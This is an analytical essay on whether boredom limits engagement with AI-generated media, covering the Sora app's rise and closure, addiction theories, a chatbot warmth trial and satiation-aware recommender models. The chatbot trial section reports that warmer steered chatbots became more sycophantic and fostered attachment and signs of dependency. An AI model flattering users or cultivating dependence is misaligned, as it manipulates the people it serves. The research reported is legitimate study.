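AI-made media is an unusually clear case because a large company ran a feed of only AI-made videos for six months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a request, got a short video with sound, and could post it to a scrolling feed much like TikTok's. They could also let friends put their face and voice into videos.

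According to Spencer Dailey's *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*, Sora topped that store within three days of its launch and reached a million downloads in under five, although users needed an invitation. In early November OpenAI relaxed the invitation rule and released an Android version, which 470,000 people installed on the first day.

Downloads then fell by two-thirds, from 3,332,200 in November to 1,128,700 in February, according to estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures, cited in ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. In the United States, weekly downloads peaked at 1.39 million in mid-November and had already fallen to 326,800 by the end of December, according to Sensor Tower's *Top 5 Photo and Video Apps in the US* (2026).

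Downloads are a poor measure of boredom, though, because they count new users. Once most people who wanted the app had it, downloads would have fallen even if every user had stayed. The Android release had also inflated the November figure.

Retention figures are more relevant to the question. In December 2025 Moore and Moore, in *State of Consumer AI 2025*, quoted a Sensor Tower estimate that fewer than 8% of users still opened Sora 30 days after installing it, against more than 30% for the top consumer apps. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so they had little reason to understate the figure. But the top apps are a demanding comparison. Griffith (2016) reported that fewer than a quarter of people who downloaded an ordinary app came back the next day, and that 11% were left by the first week. Those figures are old, but by that standard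 Sora lost its users about as fast as most apps do.

The best-known number is Sensor Tower's estimate that Sora's users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on it, compared with 90 minutes for TikTok's users. The Financial Times put the comparison in a headline, which Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora* reproduces, and Dailey dates it to early December. The estimate comes from an outside firm, not OpenAI, and it describes only one moment, so it can't show whether the same users were spending less time than they had in October.

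Gordon (2023) reported that American users' time on Threads, the text app that Meta launched in July 2023, fell from 21 minutes a day to about six within a week of its peak. People wrote the posts on Threads, so a steep early drop can happen without machine-made content. Such a drop also does not mean an app will fail, since Threads later grew to hundreds of millions of monthly users.

Estimates of Sora's audience in 2026 differ widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app reached about a million users, fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. Moore's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2026) gives a Sensor Tower count of more than three million daily mobile users, with the number still rising, but that looks too high. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026), which also uses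 Sensor Tower data, gives 4.7 million monthly users in March. Together, the two counts would mean that nearly two-thirds of the month's users opened Sora on any given day, compared with 36% for ChatGPT. Half a million daily users would be about 11% of the monthly total, which is consistent with few people continuing to use the app.

At launch, OpenAI announced that it was not optimizing Sora's feed for time spent and had designed the app more for making videos than for watching them. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, nearly all users made something on their first day, and 70% did so when they came back. Sora's thirteen minutes of use a day may partly reflect that design, so it is weak evidence of how much attention a company could hold with an AI feed tuned for that purpose.

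### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing its Sora video app, which went offline on 26 April. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing and a need to focus, and said the research team would keep working on simulated worlds for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* adds that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI was prioritizing products for businesses. A deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion also ended, before any money had changed hands.

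Sora was expensive to run, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how expensive. The Wall Street Journal's figure of roughly a million dollars a day comes from one unnamed person, according to a quotation in Kotaku. Barrington and Farid (2026), in *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, repeat an estimate of $15 million a day for video generation alone. Even the lower figure comes to about two dollars a day for each of 500,000 daily users. Appfigures put the app's total revenue from purchases at about $2.1 million, which would cover about two days at the lower figure.

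Generative models made novelty cheap for Sora's users, but these sums show that it was not cheap for OpenAI. As Barrington and Farid point out, OpenAI paid for each new clip, whereas TikTok's users film their own videos. In *Sayonara, Sora! Say Hello to Hollywood’s Uncertain Future Licensing to AI Giants*, Luminate asks whether even explosive growth would have saved the app. It might not have, because at these prices more users would have meant bigger losses. Video generation will probably get cheaper, and this limit will then weaken, since it came from the supplier's budget rather than from viewers getting bored.

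Copyright is another possible explanation for the decline. Many early hits used well-known characters without permission, and ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* links the decline to the legal risk and the tighter controls that followed. On this account, users lost the most entertaining part of AI video rather than tiring of it. The timing fits only partly, because OpenAI began tightening its rules in October, before downloads peaked, and the Financial Times headline from December describes an app that struggled to build an engaged audience while it was still hosting bootleg Disney material.

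There is little direct evidence that the novelty wore off. Barrington and Farid, who study digital forgeries, describe teasing each other with a handful of gimmicky videos and then losing interest, which matches habituation but covers only two people. The low retention and the halving of daily users are consistent with habituation, but also with copyright trouble and the usual decline of new apps. Several of these causes probably worked together, and a company short of chips had less reason to keep a product that most people had stopped opening.

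Interest in the wider category did not fall with Sora. In March 2026 the Chinese video generator Kling had 7.8 million monthly users, according to Bloomberg, and its weekly users rose 4% in the week after OpenAI's announcement. Kling is mainly a tool for making videos, so its growth is weak evidence of appetite for an all-AI feed. But the pattern of quick turnover began before Sora. When ChatGPT's image generator appeared in March 2025, it added a million users an hour at its peak, Moore and Moore report, and later that year people made 200 million images in the first week of Google's Nano Banana. This fits the pessimist's version, which predicts a run of crazes in which each product fades and another replaces it, although nobody has shown that the same people moved from one to the next.

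### How different AI output is

In the model above, an endless feed does little good if its videos are all somewhat alike, so the sameness of AI output matters as much as its volume. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) cites figures showing that AI generated 28% of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer in September 2025, but Deezer reported that year that such tracks drew only about 0.5% of its streams.

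Language models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with plot ideas from a language model. Judges enjoyed the stories with AI help more, but those stories also resembled one another more than the unaided ones did, so the benefit of reading one may not extend to reading fifty.

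Klinge and colleagues attribute the sameness to how language models are trained. A model learns to predict the next word, which favours common phrasings and themes. Developers then adjust it towards answers that human raters like. The researchers argue that the result is kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that appeals to stock emotions.

They tested the claim on ten short stories from the winners of a writing competition, each paired with a story that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the same premise. Readers did not know which was which. The 101 participants chose the AI story as the kitschier one in 59.5% of votes. Readers who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing picked the AI story 85% of the time, while those who took it to mean bad art picked it only 32% of the time. Overall, participants enjoyed the AI stories more.

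That last finding is good news for a company that wants to sell AI fiction, but it concerns first encounters. Klinge and colleagues explain that people tend to like what they can take in easily, but the experiment does not show how the same readers would feel after a month of such stories. Older work on pictures suggests that people tire of simple ones sooner than complex ones. But a little repetition can increase liking, as with a song that grows on a listener, so people do not always tire of conventional work right away.

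Some viewers say they are already tired of AI-generated content. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop", a term for low-effort, mass-produced AI content. The complaints included distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and scenes of cruelty to animals. Searching for an insult was bound to turn up mostly critics, but entertainment was still one of the four themes in the results. Better models remove many of the reported faults, such as misspelled signs and extra limbs. Sameness may be harder to remove if it comes from training models towards what most people like.

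There are several ways around habituation. People who write their own prompts bring in their own ideas, and some scholars whom Li and Banks cite think AI content meets a demand for very specific material that human creators could never serve at scale. Sora's most popular feature made videos feel personal by putting friends' faces into them. But the team found in testing that these clips took over the whole internal feed within days, so the feature also made the videos converge on one format.

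The simplest way to avoid sameness is to mix AI clips with other videos, and that is how most people see them. Li and Banks report that one AI-made story about a betrayed ginger cat drew 186.5 million views. On a mixed feed, the human videos give viewers a rest from the AI ones, as the unrelated videos do in the rotation example. Habituation might then limit the share of AI video in the feed without reducing the time people spend on the feed.

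## When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who tires of a game stops playing it. But wanting can persist after liking fades, and a person may then keep returning to something that has become dull. Habituation removes the pleasure in these cases but barely reduces use. The sceptic's argument from boredom fails here because it assumes that people do less of what they enjoy less.

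Most theories of how this happens come from drug research. Researchers don't yet know how far these theories apply to products that people only see or hear.

### Opponent processes and tolerance

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that the nervous system counters most strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, with an opposing process. While the stimulus lasts, a person feels the original reaction minus the opposing one (state A). When the stimulus stops, the opposing process continues for a while, and the person feels its effect (state B). Repetition strengthens the opposing process, so state A gets weaker while state B gets stronger and lasts longer.

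New parachutists are often terrified during the jump and stunned for several minutes after landing. After many jumps, they are only tense or eager on the way down, and the exhilaration afterwards can last for hours. Opiates follow the same pattern, except that the initial effect is pleasant and the aftereffect is unpleasant. Early on, an injection brings a rush of pleasure and then a short spell of craving. After weeks of use, it only makes the user feel normal, and going without it causes long and severe distress.

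Fading pleasure need not reduce drug use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new user feels 0 without the drug and 10 with it, so a dose improves how they feel by 10. Months later, the same person feels −15 without it and 0 with it. The pleasure has gone, but a dose now improves how they feel by 15, so they have more reason to take it than at the start.

Not every pleasure leads to a lasting cycle of craving, because some cravings fade on their own. Solomon and Corbit describe a laboratory dog that gets a single M&M. It wags its tail, eats the sweet, then stands tense and stares at the experimenter's hand. If no second sweet comes, it loses interest within 15 to 30 seconds and wanders off. They compare this to eating peanuts, which is hard to stop unless something interrupts the eater for longer than the craving lasts. Many short videos are probably similar, but a feed that starts the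 next video at once leaves no time for the craving to fade.

The theory also covers stimuli like those Tinbergen studied. A newly hatched duckling that sees a white moving object becomes attached to it, as it would to its mother, and gives distress cries when the object disappears. The cries become more frequent and intense each time experimenters show the object and take it away, and the duckling will learn to push a pole to bring the object back. Solomon's *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980) lists innate releasers, as ethologists call such triggers, among the things that often lead to tolerance and withdrawal when repeated.

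American psychiatrists define drug tolerance as needing markedly more of a substance to get the same effect, or getting a markedly weaker effect from the same amount. Someone with tolerance may take more, as opiate users often do, although the sceptic expects a weaker effect to drive people away. Stopping is hardest when tolerance is greatest, but disuse weakens opponent processes, so a person who stays away should recover in time. Solomon and Corbit thought that recovery from opiates could take months and might never be complete.

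Withdrawal can't be the whole explanation, however. Cocaine is highly addictive, yet the distress of giving it up can be modest and short. Many people also get through withdrawal in a detoxification programme, then start using again months later when they return to their old surroundings.

### Wanting that grows by itself

In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different theory, incentive sensitization. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces it to experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers in the 1980s thought produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in the reward areas of some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food, water or any other reward,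 but they still licked their lips when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without seeming to enjoy it more.

According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive in vulnerable people. Their wanting then flares up whenever they meet a cue, such as a place where they used to take the drug, and this over-reaction can last for years after they stop. Their liking may fall, but Robinson and Berridge point out that it often does not. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has reached overshoot.

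Wanting can persist without noticeable pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press a button that delivered salt water or one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often. Some of the strongest human evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or internet use.

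Those patients show that excess wanting can attach to ordinary activities, but a medicine caused theirs. It is less certain whether a gambling machine or an app can sensitize a healthy brain. In brain scans, some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters react strongly to cues, much as drug users do, but it is hard to tell from the scans whether the activity caused the reaction or these people were unusual from the start. Robinson and Berridge now believe that the activity alone does sensitize some vulnerable people. They also cite experiments in which rats were more strongly attracted to a cue that was followed by food half the time than to one that was always followed by food. If people respond similarly, a feed in which only some videos are good could be harder to leave than one in which all of them are.

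Sensitization does not happen to everyone. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. For them, the internal limits the sceptic relies on do eventually work, though drugs may have seriously harmed them by then.

### Rats with one hour and rats with six

An animal's drug use is more likely to stay steady when its daily access is short. Rats that could press a lever for intravenous cocaine for three hours a day or less usually took about the same amount every day. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which Serge Ahmed and George Koob compared one hour of daily access with six. Twelve rats with one hour a day took a low, stable amount. Twelve rats with six hours were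 taking significantly more by the fifth session, and their intake continued to rise over the 22 sessions.

The extra time itself does not explain the rise, because the six-hour rats also took more during the first hour of each session. They took almost twice as much as the other rats at every dose tested. Rats with eleven hours of daily access to heroin escalated their intake in a similar way.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for a cause by implanting electrodes in the rats' brains, as Olds had done, and measuring the smallest current that a rat would work for. This threshold rose from session to session in the six-hour rats but not in the one-hour rats, which suggests that the six-hour rats' reward system was becoming less responsive. The rise persisted between sessions and came before these rats increased their cocaine use from about 76 injections a session to 125. Koob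 and colleagues see this as support for an opponent-process account, in which the animal takes more of the drug to make up for a worsening baseline.

Other laboratories have partly confirmed the pattern. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, a later study, intake was again stable with one hour of access and rose with six. But in *Impacts of Self-Administered 3,4-Methylenedioxypyrovalerone (MDPV) Alone, and in Combination with Caffeine*, an experiment mainly about another stimulant, rats' cocaine intake stayed flat for six weeks even in twelve-hour sessions. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 37 genetically varied rats were taking more by the second session with only two hours of access a day.

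Ramborger and colleagues also tested the rival explanations. They injected each rat with a fixed dose at several stages and measured how much it moved. Over the experiment 22 rats became less responsive and 14 more so, but the two groups took similar amounts of cocaine. The rats' behaviour in the fifteen minutes before a session, when the lever was still out of reach, predicted their intake better. Rats that moved about most and kept visiting the lever's position before sessions in the two-hour phase went on to take more in the six-hour phase. This anticipation increased after two or three days without the drug. A break that would restore the pleasure of a song heard too often may therefore make an addict want the drug more. The result favours incentive sensitization, though movement is only a rough measure of a drug's effect and is weak evidence of whether the rats' pleasure had changed.

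Rats that showed little anticipation at first had caught up by the end of the six-hour phase, in both anticipation and cocaine use, so enough exposure wore down their early resistance. In the original comparison, the one-hour rats stayed stable because of an external limit: the experimenter took the lever away. Stable use under restricted access is therefore poor evidence of how the same animal will behave when access is easy. Cocaine acts on the brain far more directly than any video does, though, so these experiments can't show that hours of scrolling would escalate in the same way.

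### A threshold between light and heavy use

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, offered a model of how past use affects present use. Let *c* be a person's current consumption and *S* a stock that past consumption has built up. In its simplest form, the stock changes according to

rate of change of *S* = *c* − *δS*

where *δ* is the fraction of the stock that fades in each period. A harmful addiction has two effects on the person. A larger stock makes any given amount less satisfying, which is tolerance. It also makes each additional unit more valuable, as in the invented example where the gain from a dose rose from 10 to 15. If that increase outweighs the expected future harm from a larger stock, then using more today leads to using more tomorrow. Becker and Murphy take this as their definition of addiction, and they apply it to television and music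 as well as to drugs.

Consumption is steady when *c* = *δS*, meaning that present use exactly replaces what fades. Becker and Murphy show that there can be more than one such point, including an unstable one. If someone is slightly below the unstable point, their consumption falls to zero, and if slightly above, it climbs to a much higher level and settles there.

A small change to the model gives a low level above zero. Let *h* be the size of the stock, measured as the weekly hours of use that would just maintain it, and suppose a player of some game chooses to play

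hours this week = 1.8 + 25.2 × *h*² / (*h*² + 180)

The constants are invented, and they give an S-shaped curve:

| Stock (hours a week that would maintain it) | Hours the person plays | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | The stock grows |
| 3 | 3.0 | Stable low level |
| 5 | 4.9 | The stock shrinks |
| 6 | 6.0 | Threshold |
| 8 | 8.4 | The stock grows |
| 12 | 13.0 | The stock grows |
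| 18 | 18.0 | Stable high level |
| 24 | 21.0 | The stock shrinks |

A player with a stock of five hours drifts back to three. If a long holiday or a spell of unemployment raises the stock to eight, the same player drifts up towards 18 and stays there afterwards. The climb is slow. If half the stock fades and is replaced each month, going from eight hours to twelve takes about a year, and no month looks much worse than the one before. Becker and Murphy similarly argue that a temporary shock such as a divorce can set off a lasting addiction. Their theory also implies that strong addictions have to end abruptly. In the example, a player at 18 hours has to get the stock below six to quit, because one who cuts it only to eight will drift back up.

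Escalation can remove the low level. Suppose the studio improves the game enough that everyone plays a quarter of an hour more each week at every size of stock. The curve then no longer meets the steady line anywhere below 18 hours, and a player who was content with three hours drifts up to nearly 19 over several years. Such a small change has this effect only because the invented numbers put the low level and the threshold close together. With a wider gap, the studio would need a larger improvement. Use still stops growing at the high level without outside restraint, so an internal limit *L* exists here too, at about six times the level where the player started.

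Whether 18 hours counts as overshoot depends on how well people foresee the consequences. In Becker and Murphy's model, consumers plan ahead with stable preferences, so a heavy user has weighed the costs and still prefers to go on. Critics doubt this because many addicts want to quit, pay for help, or ask others to keep the drug away from them, which a person following a consistent plan would have little reason to do. Becker, Grossman and Murphy later tested the model on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 and concluded that smoking fits the theory's definition of addiction. But state sales are weak evidence about what a smoker expected when starting at fifteen. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

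The threshold remains despite this objection. The model allows people to discount the future to any degree, and fully short-sighted consumers can become addicted whenever past use makes present use more valuable. The table does not assume foresight either. But without foresight, there is no reason to think the heavy user chose well or would make the same choice again.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

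Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk regularly to an AI system. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults in the spring of 2025. Participants talked to versions of the same chatbot that behaved more or less like a friend.

The researchers used a steering vector to vary precisely how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to them to push the model's behaviour in one direction. They trained theirs on thousands of paired replies, in which one reply sought a relationship through humour, simulated emotion or claims of personal experience, and the other was formal and detached. They then applied the vector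 to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five strengths (*λ*) ranging from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (warmest).

A written instruction to be warm would have been easier, but users can get a model to stop following it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study of 297 people, a stronger vector made the chatbot seem steadily warmer without making it less coherent. A warmer setting also made the model more sycophantic, so participants may have responded partly to being agreed with.

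In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

The gap in liking narrowed with repeated use, as sceptics would expect. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth. The warm versions lost 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the cold chatbots more. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and hardly changed.

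Wanting, however, increased. Once a week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also steeper with the warm versions. At the end, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect the researchers did not find after a single session. Talking to a warm chatbot improved people's mood at first, but the improvement shrank, and after four weeks there was no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

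Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (*λ* = 0.5) and were lower at full strength. Like sweetness, an AI companion's warmth has a bliss point. This limit protects users very little, because people became most attached at the same setting they found most engaging. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The median 2025 model corresponded to *λ* = 0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

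The researchers also traced how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month, and sorted participants into four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% (growing engagement) | 13.8% (healthy satiation) |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (disengagement) |

More than half of the people whose liking for the chatbot fell came to want it more, rather than being in the disengagement group. This suggests that fading pleasure does not reliably end use.

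Warmth slightly raised the share of people with signs of dependency. The published odds ratios imply that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, against 21% with a cold one, and that about 27% did with a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics, against 18% with a cold one that discussed politics. The number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed for one more of them to be affected, was 23 for the first comparison and 11 for the second. Most of the people who fitted the profile would therefore probably have done so with a cold chatbot too.

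The profiles are rough. They depend only on whether each person's trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. Wanting is measured by a single question about sadness, although in Robinson and Berridge's theory it is a drive that people may not be aware of. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending. "Harm" here means fitting the profile, and the trial found no loss of health from warmth.

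As well as asking people questions, the study measured their behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high for people who had talked to it for a month as for those who had had a single session, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. The warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because the coldest chatbot also got many.

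The trial's main limitation is that the researchers set the amount of use. They paid people to talk for a few minutes each weekday, so the trial can't show whether those who wanted more would have talked more. A month is also too short to tell whether the attachment would have kept growing or faded like the pleasure. Still, in some people attachment rose as pleasure fell, which casts doubt on the assumption that boredom alone will end use.

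### Why averages mislead

If a product has a threshold like the one in the model, people will tend to divide into many light users and a few heavy ones. Becker and Murphy expected this of highly addictive goods and gave cigarettes and cocaine as examples. They thought drinking was spread more evenly because alcohol does not addict most people.

Drinking is very unevenly distributed. The economist Philip Cook, using an American survey from the early 2000s, estimated that the tenth of adults who drank most averaged about 74 drinks a week and consumed well over half of all the alcohol. Around 30% of adults did not drink at all, and half had less than one drink a week. The average over all adults was about ten drinks a week, though very few drank close to that amount. Gambling profits are also concentrated. In 2020 a committee of the British House of Lords reported that the industry made 60%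 of its profits from the 5% of its customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

When use is this uneven, the average can fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose 90 people play a game for three hours a week and ten play for 18, for an average of 4.5 hours. The 90 then get bored and cut back to two hours, while the ten go up to 24. The average falls to 4.2 hours. It would be true that most players were tiring of the game, but the heaviest players would have increased their time by a third. Cowen cited a fall in young people's average time on social platforms, but the heaviest users' time could have fallen or risen. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or at least compare the whole distribution from year to year.

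When a small group of heavy users brings in most of the money, a company can lose many casual customers to boredom without losing much income, and it has reason to design for those who stay. This weakens the argument that an overly addictive product drives away its own market, at least where heavy users pay more than light ones. A game with a flat monthly subscription, by contrast, earns no more from heavy players than from light ones.

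Surveys probably measure heavy use least accurately. Americans report drinking only about half of the alcohol sold, so Cook nearly doubled everyone's answers to match sales. If heavy drinkers understate their drinking by a larger proportion than light drinkers do, even his figures are too low for the heaviest drinkers.

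## How recommender systems adapt to satiation

Video platforms record what each person watches, skips and returns to, so they don't need surveys, which measure heavy use poorly. A recommender system is software that uses these records to choose what a person sees next. If a viewer starts to tire of something, the records show it within minutes, and the system can change what it offers.

### Bandits with satiation

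Engineers often treat the choice of what to show as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull reveals a little about that machine's rate, so the gambler has to divide pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. In a recommender system, the machines are types of item, a pull means showing one, and the payout is a click or some minutes of viewing. The basic version assumes that payout rates never change, so a system that has found a viewer's favourite type should show little else.

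Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, dropped this assumption. Each type of item has a satiation level *s*, which starts at zero and changes after every step:

new *s* = *γ* × (*s* + *u*)

Here *u* is 1 if the system has just shown that type and 0 if it has not, and *γ* is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. Showing an item of that type earns

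reward = *b* − *λ* × *s*

where *b* is the reward when the viewer is fresh and *λ* is how strongly satiation reduces it. (The full model also adds random noise.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer likes comedy (*b* = 10) much more than cookery (*b* = 6), and that *γ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4 for both. The first comedy video gives a reward of 10. Satiation with comedy then rises to 0.5, so the second gives 8 and the third 7, and the reward approaches 6 without reaching it.

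| What the system shows | Rewards from the first six videos | Total over 20 videos | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 10, 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.13 | 128 | 6.00 |
| Comedy and cookery in turn | 10, 6, 9, 5, 8.75, 4.75 | 137 | 6.67 |
| Two comedies, then one cookery | 10, 8, 6, 8.5, 7.25, 5.5 | 144 | 6.95 |

A greedy system, which always picks the video with the highest immediate reward, would never show cookery, because a comedy video earns slightly more than 6 even when the viewer is tired of comedy. Alternating the two does 11% better in the long run, since each cookery video gives the viewer time to recover from comedy. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which the greedy system is not optimal. They also prove that it is optimal when all types have the same *b*, *γ* and *λ*, in which case it shows them in rotation.

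To do better than a greedy strategy, a recommender system has to estimate how quickly users tire of each type of content and how quickly their interest recovers. Liu and colleagues' algorithm first shows each type several times in a row to measure these rates. It then plans ahead in short stretches, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

Enough variety almost removes satiation in this model, as with the rotation of unrelated videos described earlier. If the viewer liked ten types as much as comedy, every video would earn at least 9.99 out of 10. The model overstates the benefit of variety because it lets each type recover independently and leaves out satiation with viewing as a whole. Viewers can also tire of novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a point past which more unfamiliar content stops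 helping, and that existing systems miss it because they usually add novelty until their average results decline.

The same mathematics can help people who want to prompt others less often. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to phone messages that encourage exercise, since recipients habituate to these messages too. On data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the paper's method came closer to the ideal schedule than existing methods.

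In all these models, the reward is something the system can record, usually behaviour. Some participants in the four-week chatbot trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If such people keep clicking, a system that learns from clicks will detect no satiation and so will not adapt to it.

### When breaks increase engagement

Some platforms let users set a reminder to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, worked out when suggesting breaks would benefit a company that wants as much use as possible. They used ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with use as the predator and interest as the prey. In their model, if use grows too fast, interest runs out and use collapses.

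Let *n* be how often a user asks the platform for something, *z* their interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of requests that the platform answers by suggesting a break:

rate of change of *n* = −*αn* + *βzn*(1 − *p*)

rate of change of *z* = *γz*(1 − *z*) − *δzn*(1 − *p*)

The habit of visiting fades at rate *α*, and good recommendations build it at a rate that depends on *β* and on current interest. Interest recovers at a rate set by *γ*, and use depletes it at a rate set by *δ*. Over time the user settles where neither quantity changes. Setting both lines to zero gives *z* = *α* / (*β*(1 − *p*)) and

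*n* = (*γ*/*δ*) × (1 − *z*) / (1 − *p*)

This is highest at *p* = 1 − 2*α*/*β*, or at zero if that number is negative. The platform should therefore suggest breaks only to users whose *β* is more than twice their *α*, the people its recommendations draw in most strongly.

For a user with *γ*/*δ* = 20 requests a week and *α*/*β* = ¼, interest settles at 0.25 without breaks, and the user makes 15 requests a week. The best policy is to answer half of all requests with a break. Interest then settles at 0.5, and requests rise by a third to 20 a week.

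But half of those 20 requests end in a break, so the user watches ten videos a week instead of 15. Saig and Rosenfeld measure engagement by how often people make requests, and in their equations the number of videos watched always falls as breaks become more frequent. A company that earns money from each video would never suggest a break to this user, while one that wants frequent visits would suggest many.

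Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method of timing breaks for each user on a million film ratings from 6,040 people, simulating how users with those tastes would behave. The breaks increased engagement by about 6% compared with no breaks. A simpler rule, which suggested a break once use passed a fixed threshold, did worse even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, and a slightly lower threshold reduced engagement. The simulated users followed a version of the equations behind the method, so the test is weak evidence about real users. Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the model fits reality.

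### Google's experiments with ads

Google had evidence from real users that restraint can benefit a company, although that evidence concerned advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measured changes in people's readiness to click on ads beside its search results. They call a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness".

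Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which shows the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. These tests are bad at measuring slow changes in users' habits. A page with fewer ads gets a different number of clicks from the first day, and that immediate difference shifts with the seasons and with every other update to the system. The effect of users changing their habits is much smaller and hard to separate from those shifts.

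The researchers used two methods to measure what users had learned from the pages they had already seen. First, they ended the test after some months and showed both groups identical pages, so any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. This method gave no results until the test was over, so they added another group, drawn afresh every day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-running test group saw the same new pages, but only the test group had been seeing them for weeks. Comparing the two showed how much the test group had learned so far.

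Google tracked how ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads affected people's readiness to click. In each case, readiness moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes the direction of the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, with poor ads teaching them to ignore later ones.

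In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and business.

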